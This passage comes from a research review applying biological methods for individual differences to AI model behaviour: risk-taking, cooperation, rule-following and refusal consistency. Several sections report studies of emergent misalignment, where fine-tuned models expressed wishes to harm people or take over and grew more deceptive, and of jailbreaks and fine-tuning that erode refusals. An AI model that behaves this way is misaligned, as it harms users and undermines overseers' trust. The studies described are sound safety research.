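| Most cautious | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| Second | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Third | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Fourth | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Fifth | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| Boldest | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

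Five of the models kept the same order in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues excluded Grok 4 and report perfect agreement between the tasks, with a Kendall's W of 1.00 (p = 0.017), on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With Grok 4 included, W is about 0.62 and the p-value about 0.10.

Five of the six models keep the same order in all three rankings, and the choice of which model to leave out is unlikely to explain this. If the rankings were random, the chance of finding a model whose removal leaves the other five in the same order in all three would be at most 1 in 2,400. The pattern is therefore probably real for these tasks, but it is much less clear how often other models would be exceptions. Even if these six were a random sample of models, one exception in six is compatible with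 a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

The ranking may reflect how models rate danger rather than how bold they are. If a model habitually gives high danger ratings, it might rate a risk at 60 that other models rate at 40, and so look bolder than they do when it accepts the same risk. If it has this habit in every task, its rank will be stable even if its decisions are no bolder than other models'. Comparing the models' decisions in identical situations, without using their ratings, would test this explanation.

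Other problems with the drone task may be relevant to Grok 4's reversal. The wind pushed the drone backwards or forwards along its route, so moving up or down could not correct for it. A high share of these moves may reflect detours around walls more than caution. The models also rated the danger only after the flight, so the ratings could not have guided their decisions.

The people in the study varied much more in risk attitude than the models did. Sun and colleagues attribute the models' narrow range to training that steers them towards an average of human preferences, but their experiment did not test this. Six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups were equally varied. Error in estimating each person's curve would also make people look more varied than they are, just as averaging only a few runs inflates V_among.

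### Why sensitivity was less stable

The models' ranking on risk sensitivity changed more from task to task than their ranking on risk attitude. Sun and colleagues conclude that attitude depends mainly on the model, while sensitivity depends on the combination of model and task. That may be right, but their measure of sensitivity would tend to be unstable anyway, because it mixes plasticity with predictability.

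They estimated the slopes with ordered logistic regression, which assumes a hidden propensity with random noise of a fixed size, like the latent scale for yes/no outcomes. Because the regression fixes the size of the noise, erratic decisions lower the estimated slope instead. If two models reduce their risk-taking by the same average amount as the danger rises, but one varies twice as much around that average, the more variable model's slope on the hidden scale will be about half as steep. A low sensitivity can therefore mean that a model responds weakly to danger or that it responds normally but inconsistently.

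### Predictability under identical conditions

Sun and colleagues measured predictability separately by giving each model the same situations 30 times each, with no memory of earlier trials. They calculated how much the danger ratings varied, as a percentage of their average. They also grouped trials with similar ratings and calculated how often the model made its most common decision.

| Model | Variation in danger ratings, average of three tasks | Most common decision: drone | Triage | Investment |
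|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 89% | 91% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 78% | 66% | 97% |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly predictable in all three tasks. For most of the others, predictability depended on the task. Grok 4 was the least consistent model in triage but one of the most consistent in investment, while Gemini 3 Pro was the reverse, so a single predictability score would be misleading for both. A model can also rate danger inconsistently but respond to its ratings consistently. Qwen3 Max's danger ratings in the drone task varied by 51.6%, yet it always made the same decision at a given danger rating.

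Some of these differences come from how the scores are calculated. Dividing the variation by the average makes low ratings look unsteady, because a standard deviation of 5 points is 50% of an average rating of 10 but only 6% of an average of 80. The decision scores have a similar weakness: a model whose usual choice lies near the boundary between two categories will switch after tiny changes, while a model in the middle of a category can vary more without affecting its score.

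An AI model's predictability also depends partly on the sampling temperature, so the figures describe each model as Sun and colleagues ran it. Lowering the temperature may make the same model more predictable without changing its average tendency much.

### Weaker evidence from a simulated economy

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) reports on four models in Agora-12, a simulated economy in which agents trade, negotiate, form alliances and try to survive on limited resources. The language condition affected survival rates differently across models (p = 0.039), although it had no clear effect on average (p = 0.235). Assigned roles made a larger difference for some models. Mistral survived 95% of the time as a "citizen" but 15% as a "merchant", while Claude Haiku's results hardly depended on its role.

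This is weaker evidence about dispositions than the poker or the three decision tasks, because survival depends on skill, luck and the other agents as well as on willingness to take risks. A p-value of 0.039 from four models is also only modest support, especially since the programme varied language, roles and starting positions and could have tested many interactions.

Jeong reports that the simulated agents' decisions deteriorated gradually as they ran out of energy, then changed abruptly when energy fell to about 20. A straight reaction norm would miss a threshold like that. To find one, researchers need to test several levels of the condition, including some close to the extremes that matter.

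### Six models are too few

None of these studies can show how slopes vary among AI models in general, because each has only four or six individuals. In *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms*, van de Pol used simulations to show that random-slope models generally need at least 40 individuals and 1,000 measurements in total to give accurate estimates, for example 25 measurements of each individual. When all individuals face the same conditions, as AI agents in an experiment usually do, van de Pol warns strongly against measuring each one only twice.

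An earlier simulation study, *Measuring individual differences in reaction norms*, recommended a lower minimum of more than 200 measurements. It found that the chance of detecting differences was highest with about half as many individuals as measurements per individual, such as 10 individuals measured 20 times each. The recommendations differ partly because the earlier study examined only whether researchers would detect variation in slopes, while van de Pol also examined how accurately they would estimate its size.

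The poker experiment on rising stakes had 720 sessions, enough to estimate each model's slope well, but only six models. The participation slopes have a standard deviation of 1.9 points per level across models. If slopes follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.2 to 4.7. At the lower end, most models would respond to rising stakes in broadly the same way, while at the upper end many would become bolder. More sessions with the same six models would barely narrow this interval, but with 40 models and the same standard deviation it would be about 1.6 to 2.5.

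Six models also provide little evidence about whether starting level and slope are related. Rong and colleagues suggest that how a model adapts depends partly on where it starts, but with a sample of six, a correlation between starting level and slope would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. Their examples don't suggest a simple relationship either, since Gemini and DeepSeek both started low but had very different slopes.

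Biologists have studied this question on a much larger scale. Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues recorded how more than 1,000 sticklebacks of known parentage explored a new environment, and how this changed over a few hours, in *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*. The genetic correlation between average behaviour and plasticity (how much behaviour changed) differed between populations. Similarly, a relationship found in one group of AI models might not hold in the next generation or in models from other developers.

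Someone choosing among six particular models can fit a separate line to each and compare the lines at the stakes the agent will face, without estimating the distribution of slopes. Predicting how an untested model will respond requires knowing how widely the lines vary across models, and estimating that takes dozens of models.

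## Behavioural syndromes: whether risk-taking, cooperation and rule-following go together

Testing an agent for every behaviour that matters takes many runs. Fewer might be needed if agents have what Sih and colleagues call behavioural syndromes, which are correlations across individuals between different behaviours, or between the same behaviour in different situations. If bolder animals are also more aggressive, for example, a test of boldness gives some information about aggression. Likewise, if the AI models that take more risks also break more rules, a short test of risk-taking could help an evaluator decide which models need closer checks. Without that correlation, a model's risk-taking results would not help predict its rule-following.

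In animals, links between different behaviours tend to be weak and may not last. Wuerz and Krüger cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.26. In their own zebra finches, aggression and shyness were linked only in young adulthood. The correlation at that age was 0.57 overall and 0.69 in females, but males showed no link.

### Why a raw correlation can mislead

Suppose three agents each receive 100 coins in every run. They can stake coins on a gamble, give them to a partner or keep them. Each agent completes 100 runs, behaving one way in half of them and another way in the rest.

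| Agent | Half of its runs | Other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stakes 40, gives 0 | Stakes 0, gives 40 | Stakes 20, gives 20 |
| B | Stakes 50, gives 10 | Stakes 10, gives 50 | Stakes 30, gives 30 |
| C | Stakes 60, gives 20 | Stakes 20, gives 60 | Stakes 40, gives 40 |

Each agent gives less in runs where it stakes more, so the correlation within each agent is −1. The correlation between the agents' averages is +1, because agents that stake more on average also give more. The most cautious agent, A, gives the least, but a researcher who pools all 300 runs gets a raw correlation of −0.71 and could wrongly conclude that cautious agents are more generous.

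Only the correlation across agents is a syndrome. To separate it from the correlation within agents, researchers fit a mixed-effects model to both behaviours at once:

risk score = mean + individual's risk effect + residual

cooperation score = mean + individual's cooperation effect + residual

The model estimates how the two individual effects vary together, and how the two residuals from the same run vary together. Dividing each covariance by the matching standard deviations gives a correlation among individuals, r_among, and one within individuals, r_within. If R₁ and R₂ are the repeatabilities of the two behaviours, the raw correlation between single scores is:

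raw correlation = r_among × √(R₁R₂) + r_within × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

In the example, differences between agents account for one-seventh of the variance in each behaviour, so the raw correlation is 1/7 − 6/7, or −0.71.

The formula also casts some doubt on the finches' syndrome. In young adults, boldness had a repeatability of 0.16 and aggression 0.29. Even if the birds' underlying boldness and aggression were perfectly correlated, the raw correlation would be only 0.22 between single scores, or 0.35 between averages of two. If these repeatabilities are accurate, much of the observed correlation of 0.57 must have come from things that affected both behaviours in the same test round, but both estimates are imprecise.

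Low repeatability can also hide a syndrome. If both behaviours have a repeatability of 0.37 and are uncorrelated within individuals, a correlation of 0.7 among individuals shrinks to 0.26 in single scores. AI researchers can avoid both problems fairly easily. When an agent without memory does the two tests in separate conversations, the residuals from the two tests should be uncorrelated, and averaging many runs then brings the raw correlation close to r_among. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.5 would still have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.86.

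A third variable can also create a correlation. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used cautious, neutral and bold personas to create 800 agents from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and paired them in a foraging game. Agents that gave more weight to their partner's payoff were slightly less inclined to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures (a correlation of −0.15). Adjusting for the distance between the partners' choices reduced the correlation to −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

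### Does a cooperative model cooperate in every game?

Cooperation offers the best evidence on whether a disposition carries over between situations. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games against one another and against fixed strategies, for a total of 826,990 decisions. The individuals here are released models. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%:

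| Developer | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four Sonnet and Opus models, 69.0% to 71.5%; two smaller Haiku models, 39.3% and 39.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8%; Gemini 3 Pro, 56.2%; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% (26.5% in its "thinking" version); Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3%; GPT-5.4, 48.4%; GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini, 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |

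Trust followed a similar pattern, with GPT-5 Nano lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. Affonso concludes that bargaining is independent of cooperation, since models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total however cooperative they were. But Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones, as would be expected if more cooperative models made lower demands. Correlating demands with cooperation across the 25 models would be more informative than either observation.

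The study provides little evidence about whether cooperation goes with risk-taking, because 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on its risk index. That leaves almost no variation in risk-taking to correlate with cooperation. The games may be the reason, since models differed clearly in how boldly they played poker.

Models with high cooperation rates can still behave differently. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases up to the ninth round but never in the tenth.

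*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on one-shot decisions in 1,535 realistic scenarios, such as whether a defence minister should accept limits on autonomous weapons. Each scenario had the structure of a standard game. In a stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In chicken, the worst outcome comes when neither player gives way. The scores are the percentage of choices that maximised the players' combined payoff.

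| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 70 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 84 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 72 | 88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 79 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 72 | 90 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 39 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 31 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 64 | 66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 55 | 89 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 85 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 85 | 91 |
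| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 38 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 31 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 26 | 87 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 20 | 54 |

The models' ranking by cooperation is only partly consistent across games. Calculated from these scores, the rank correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is 0.55, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.83. Between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken it is 0.46, which is not statistically significant for 15 models. Noise is unlikely to explain the differences in ranking. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts, and when Cobben and colleagues repeated a subset of the scenarios five times, its scores had standard deviations of only 2 and 3 points.

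The ranking also changes between studies. GPT-5 Nano was far less cooperative than Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games (1.5% versus 56.2%) but far more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma scenarios (49% versus 9%). Gemini's low score fits its behaviour in the last round of the repeated games, because a one-shot game has no later rounds either. This doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's reversal, but the realistic stakes may have discouraged it from treating the decision as an abstract puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5, however, cooperated at a high rate in both studies, so some models may have a broad disposition to cooperate.

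Instructions can remove most of the differences. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six model set-ups to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas, with three repeats of each match-up. The newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% in a game about contributing to a common fund. Its cooperation was not clearly generosity, because it sometimes reasoned that defecting was better whatever the partner did, then chose at random "to stay unpredictable". When the same partners met repeatedly, average payoffs rose from 7% to 59% on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

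This design also makes cooperation conflict with rule-following. A model told to maximise its own points disobeys if it cooperates in a one-shot game. A researcher who used these games to measure cooperation, and counted obedience to that instruction as rule-following, would find a negative correlation caused by the experiment's design.

### Does rule-following hold together?

Rule-following may not be a single behaviour at all. *MTI* profiled ten small open models, with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, on four axes:

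- **Reactivity:** how much a model's output changes when the wording or setting changes but the task doesn't.
- **Compliance:** how far it follows instructions or gives in to pressure when these conflict with its usual behaviour.
- **Sociality:** how much attention it gives to the user's feelings and the relationship without being asked.
- **Resilience:** how well its answers hold up under overload, contradictions or false premises.

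Compliance had two measures. One was whether the model obeyed formatting rules, such as writing exactly three sentences. The other was how often it abandoned an opinion, for example about remote work, as a simulated user pushed back over five turns. Across the nine models with instruction training, the two had a correlation of 0.002. Qwen3 obeyed formatting rules best and never abandoned an opinion.

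*MTI* also distinguishes yielding on opinions from yielding on facts. The factual test included a false premise in a task, such as the claim that Seoul is no longer South Korea's capital. Gemma 2 yielded on every opinion but scored 0.93 out of 1 for resisting false premises, while Qwen3 yielded on no opinions and had the lowest score for resisting false premises, 0.81. The correlation between yielding on opinions and resisting false premises, calculated from the published scores, is 0.07.

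With only nine models, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.002 runs from about −0.66 to 0.66, so the true link could be absent or fairly strong in either direction. The claim that the four axes are independent is also uncertain, because it rests on correlations of up to 0.41 from this small sample. Contrasting cases such as Gemma 2 and Qwen3 are better evidence, because two reliable exceptions can rule out a perfect link even in a small sample. But *MTI* tested each model at a sampling temperature of zero and reports no repeated measurements, so we don't know whether the exceptions would recur with other questions.

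The scoring is also fragile, because simple scripts looked for keywords and no person checked the results. One of the paper's examples of an abandoned opinion is a move from "remote work is more productive" to "office work has advantages", although someone could hold both views. The tenth model, which had no instruction training, also scored zero for abandoning opinions, perhaps because it hardly took part in the conversation.

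One author, Jihoon Jeong, designed the axes for *MTI*, wrote the tests and set the cut-offs using the same ten models. The results are a good reason to test obedience to instructions, resistance to social pressure and resistance to false claims separately, but they do not establish that these behaviours are unrelated, least of all in models with far more than 9 billion weights.

### Changing one behaviour and watching the others

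An experiment can test a link more directly by changing one behaviour and measuring the others. Animal breeders do this when they select for a single trait. In Wuerz and Krüger's study, subadult finches from lines bred for low exploration were also less willing to approach an unfamiliar object. However, the effect disappeared when the analysis excluded birds with minimum or maximum scores.

Prompting is a quick way to run this experiment on AI. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Mizuki Sakai and colleagues in which three OpenAI models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompts set one personality trait very high or very low. Agreeableness raised cooperation, and the other four traits had little effect. This is weak evidence of a syndrome, because telling a model to be agreeable is close to telling it to cooperate.

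Further training provides a stronger test, because training a model in one behaviour can change very different ones. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice also gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts.

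The effect is not universal, however. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two training seeds for each. They trained matching versions on secure code, so that they could subtract the effects of training on code in general. Each model completed 240 sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. This table lists the five open models with a significant loss of alignment on at least one seed:

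| Model | Loss of alignment, first seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect on either seed. A test with one seed could have found the effect in two open models or in five, depending on the seed. The seeds may not have caused this difference, because two results can be nearly the same even when only one is significant. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how much training runs vary. The loss was larger with the second seed in all five models, which may be a sign of something those runs shared, such as the order of the training examples.

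In the open models, loss of alignment and loss of truthfulness occurred together only slightly more often than chance would predict. Of the 24 combinations of model and seed, 7 lost alignment, 13 became less truthful and 5 did both, compared with about 4 expected if the two effects were unrelated. In GPT-4o, by contrast, deception, untruthfulness and general misalignment all rose. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the open models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before their alignment fell significantly, so a model can write insecure code, at least for a time, without wishing people harm.

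Studies of the mechanism also provide evidence against a single switch between good and bad behaviour. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice develop similar "misalignment directions" in their internal activity, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found little similarity between these and the directions from models trained on insecure code. Removing a bad-advice model's own direction made it less misaligned, while removing the insecure-code model's direction made it more misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. The effect also varies across questions, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which answers would get worse.

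Emergent misalignment is good evidence that training can change several behaviours at once. It is weaker evidence of a syndrome among ordinary models, which differ because of many choices about data and training, not because someone deliberately trained one fault into them. The experiments scored what models wrote about harm, power and authority, and none tested whether a model that becomes more willing to break rules also takes larger gambles or betrays partners in a game.

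### Why fifty models are not fifty individuals

Most of the correlations in this section treat each model as a separate piece of evidence, even though models from one developer share training data, methods and often a common ancestor. The four Sonnet and Opus models in Affonso's study cooperated at rates within 2.5 points of one another, so they may amount to little more than one observation of Anthropic's training. The same problem affects the six factors from agent logs, which came from 80 models, many of them closely related.

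If one developer's 25 models are all cautious and cooperative, and another's 25 are all bold and selfish, caution and cooperation will correlate strongly across the 50 models. But the correlation comes from only one comparison, between two developers whose models may differ in the two traits for unrelated reasons.

In less extreme cases, a rough formula gives the number of unrelated models that would provide the same amount of evidence about a correlation:

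effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*₁ × *ρ*₂)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number in each family, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the correlations between models in the same family for the two behaviours. With 50 models in ten families of five, and both correlations at 0.8, the effective number of models is 14. A correlation then has to exceed 0.53 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.28 for 50 unrelated models.

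Biologists face the same difficulty when they compare species, since two kinds of finch may both be bold only because their common ancestor was. One solution, called independent contrasts, uses a family tree to pair each species with its closest relative. The researcher subtracts one's score from the other's for both behaviours. These differences arose after the two species split, so they don't depend on what both inherited. The researcher then estimates each ancestor's scores from its descendants, compares the ancestors in the same way, and scales every difference by the time it had to develop. If two behaviours evolve together, the differences in one should correlate with the differences in the other. A mixed-effects model can also account for ancestry, using an extra term that makes the expected resemblance between two species depend on how much of their history they share.

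Applying a simplified version of the first step to Cobben and colleagues' published scores shows how much this can matter. Each row gives the first model's score minus the second's, in percentage points.

| Related models | Difference in prisoner's dilemma | Difference in stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +23 | −2 |
| GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano | +17 | −25 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 | +15 | −24 |
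| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B | +14 | +47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro | +9 | +54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +5 |

In only three of the six pairs of related models, the model that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma also cooperated more in the stag hunt. The within-pair differences in the two games have a correlation of about 0.12, compared with a rank correlation of 0.55 across all 15 models. Six pairs are too few to show that the link is absent within families, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise. But these results don't support using cooperation in one game to predict which of two related models will cooperate more in the other.

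A full correction would require a family tree of the models, and developers rarely publish enough information to draw one. The true history may not be a tree, because a model may acquire behaviours from a competitor's product as well as from its own predecessors. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that misalignment can spread this way through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Separate training runs of a single recipe avoid this problem because they are all equally related. A correlation across 40 such runs would rest on 40 independent individuals, though it would apply only to that recipe.

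## Differences between training runs, seeds and checkpoints

Two training runs of one recipe resemble two genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions, because chance can still make them diverge. Experiments on such animals have found lasting differences in behaviour, although biologists commonly attribute individuality to differences in genes or surroundings. The best of these experiments also trace the stage at which the differences arise.

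### Identical animals, different behaviour

The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf isolated newborn mollies in identical compartments and tested them at seven weeks. They measured how far each fish swam in five minutes on each of four days. Consistent differences between the fish accounted for about 30% of the variation. Other newborns spent 7 or 28 days with their siblings before isolation, and they differed from one another no more than the fish that had grown up alone.

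In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 mollies every three seconds during daylight for ten weeks to find out when the differences appear. Swimming speed already had a repeatability of 0.65 on the first day of life. Fish that swam faster in the first week still tended to be faster in the tenth, and the differences between them grew with age. The fish had therefore begun to differ before birth, or in the few hours before the researchers moved them to their tanks.

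Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks. They separated differences between mothers from differences between fish with the same mother:

| Behaviour | Variance between mothers | Variance between fish of one mother |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming speed | 66% | 6% |
| Time near a refuge | 2% | 27% |

The mothers were themselves clones from a single line, and their own behaviour did not predict that of their offspring. They may have passed on something else, such as different amounts of a hormone. With only 13 mothers, the estimate of their share of the variance in speed is imprecise (37% to 89%), but the contrast between the two behaviours is clear. Without a term for mothers, most of that 66% would have been attributed to differences between individual fish. This may partly explain why Laskowski and colleagues, who had only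 eight mothers and found no maternal effect, reported a higher repeatability for speed.

Experience can also create differences. Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues, in *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, kept 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure and found that the mice differed more in how they explored as they aged. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, added a control group of 40 mice in ordinary cages. After 15 weeks, the mice in the large enclosure varied more than the controls in how they explored and in how many new brain cells had survived, but not in body weight or blood sugar. A model's weights don't change with use, so the fish are a closer parallel to training runs than the mice are.

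### A twin study of refusal

Like the mollies, language models have a layered ancestry. Two of them can share a recipe, a pretraining run or both. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used these layers for a twin study of refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. (A jailbreak is a harmful request worded to get past a model's refusals.)

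Chang and colleagues began with DataDecide, a public collection of models with 1 billion weights. It includes 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of texts and of rules for filtering and mixing them, and three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in their seed. The team then gave two copies of each of the 75 pretrained models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models.

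Every model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests, and another model judged which responses were refusals. The results give each model a refusal profile, which lists how often it failed to refuse each request. Chang and colleagues correlated the profiles of every pair of models:

| What the two models share | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
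| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Changing the order of examples in post-training made almost no difference to which requests a model refused. A new pretraining run made a considerable difference, and changing the data as well added little more. The differences between paired models increased in this order for all 25 recipes.

Models from one pretraining run have more in common than the identical twins Chang and colleagues compare them to. The models share everything they learned in pretraining, whereas twins share genes and then develop separately. Models pretrained separately with the same recipe are more like the cloned fish, and they differ from one another as the fish do.

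A refusal profile also meets the definition of a disposition, because it recurs and distinguishes one individual from another. Chang and colleagues compared one model from each pretraining run with 75 models that had the other post-training seed. The model with the closest refusal profile always came from the same pretraining run, and this held 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen requests. When a model came from an unfamiliar run, they identified its data recipe in only 24 of 50 cases.

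### Removing the noise from a correlation

The correlations in the table describe the models' underlying tendencies. Correlations between raw results would be lower, because 20 responses measure a tendency imprecisely. Even two tests of the same model would not correlate perfectly. For example, if a model refuses a request half the time, the share of refusals in 20 responses has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

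Chang and colleagues corrected for this in three steps:

1. They split each model's 20 responses to a request into two sets of ten, which gave two profiles per model, and correlated these.
2. They used the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate the reliability, *ρ*, of the profile from all 20 responses.
3. They divided the raw correlation between two models, *r*, by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

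corrected correlation = *r* / √(*ρ*ₐ × *ρ*ᵦ)

Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.90 in both models. The reliability of each full profile is then 1.8 / 1.9, or 0.947. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.77 between the models by this reliability gives 0.81. This calculation rearranges the formula for raw correlations from the discussion of behavioural syndromes, assuming that the noise in one model's results is unrelated to the noise in the other's.

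The correction removes the effect of chance but not of repeated errors by the judge. The judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which an audit of its labels lowered to 28%. Models from one pretraining run often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake about both and exaggerate their agreement. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. Using their labels, the correlation between models from the same run was 0.156 higher than between models from different runs (interval 0.036 to 0.294). Using the judge's labels for the same responses, the difference was 0.203. The effect of the pretraining run is therefore not a product of the judge's errors, although they may have enlarged it.

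### Which requests, and how often

The models' average refusal rates vary for different reasons than their profiles do. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in average rates among the 150 models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

The three correlations can be used to split the profiles in a similar way, if the models' rates vary to a similar degree across requests. The correlation of 0.779 between unrelated models reflects consensus, since all models tend to refuse some requests more than others. Of the remaining 0.221, sharing a recipe accounts for 0.032, sharing a pretraining run for another 0.173, and the post-training seed for the last 0.016.

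| Source of difference between models | Which requests they refuse | How often they refuse overall |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

The percentages in the middle column come from this rough calculation and don't add up to 100 because of rounding. Those in the right column have wide intervals (12% to 70% for the recipe, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed), so the pretraining run could matter more than the recipe even for the average rate. For the profiles, the pretraining run's lead over the recipe is too large for this kind of uncertainty to reverse.

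The level that matters depends on the behaviour. Whether one data recipe produces more cautious models than another is a question about averages, and the recipe has a substantial effect on the average. But a single model is a poor guide to it. A model's average rate typically lies 3.4 percentage points from its recipe's average, and the recipe averages themselves have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe.

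Results for individual requests carry over from one model to another even less well. Of the requests that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, 75% met the same threshold in another model from the same pretraining run, 61% in a model from a different run of the same recipe, and 59% in a model from a different recipe.

The main experiment found a small effect of the recipe, but it compared only 25 recipes for general pretraining text and gave every model the same safety training. When Chang and colleagues repeated part of the study with different safety data, the advantage for models from one run was nearly the same (0.178, compared with 0.175), so the importance of the run doesn't depend on one set of safety examples. Changing the safety data could still alter refusals a great deal in every run at once.

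### The same seed does not give the same model

Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more, from identical starting weights and with the same data in the same order. The repeats matched the original less closely than models from one run match each other.

Repeating a training run with the same seed did not come close to reproducing the original. The original and its two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844. For this recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models from one run at 0.985, so using the same seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. The two repeats correlated with each other at only 0.851, even though they ran on the same hardware and software. In a further test, sharing only the starting weights or only the order of the data had no detectable effect.

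The likely cause is that graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order. This changes the rounding slightly, and training can amplify these changes over many steps. Biologists face a similar puzzle. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* found clear individual preferences among genetically identical fruit flies, and its candidates for the original cause range from the random motion of molecules to how full the food containers were.

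These repeats came from one seed of one recipe, so the 0.844 may not be typical. If it is, a developer who loses a model's weights can't recreate its particular refusals by retraining with the same recipe and seed. The individual would then be the completed training run, since the seed only partly determines how the model turns out.

### Seeds in fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on data for their own purposes. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, of 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on each of two sets of ordinary questions and answers that left out anything about safety. They trained each combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and measured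 its harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially with every combination of model and data, so that finding didn't depend on the choice of seed. The size of the increase varied, and in the most extreme case the smaller model's harmfulness after four passes was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

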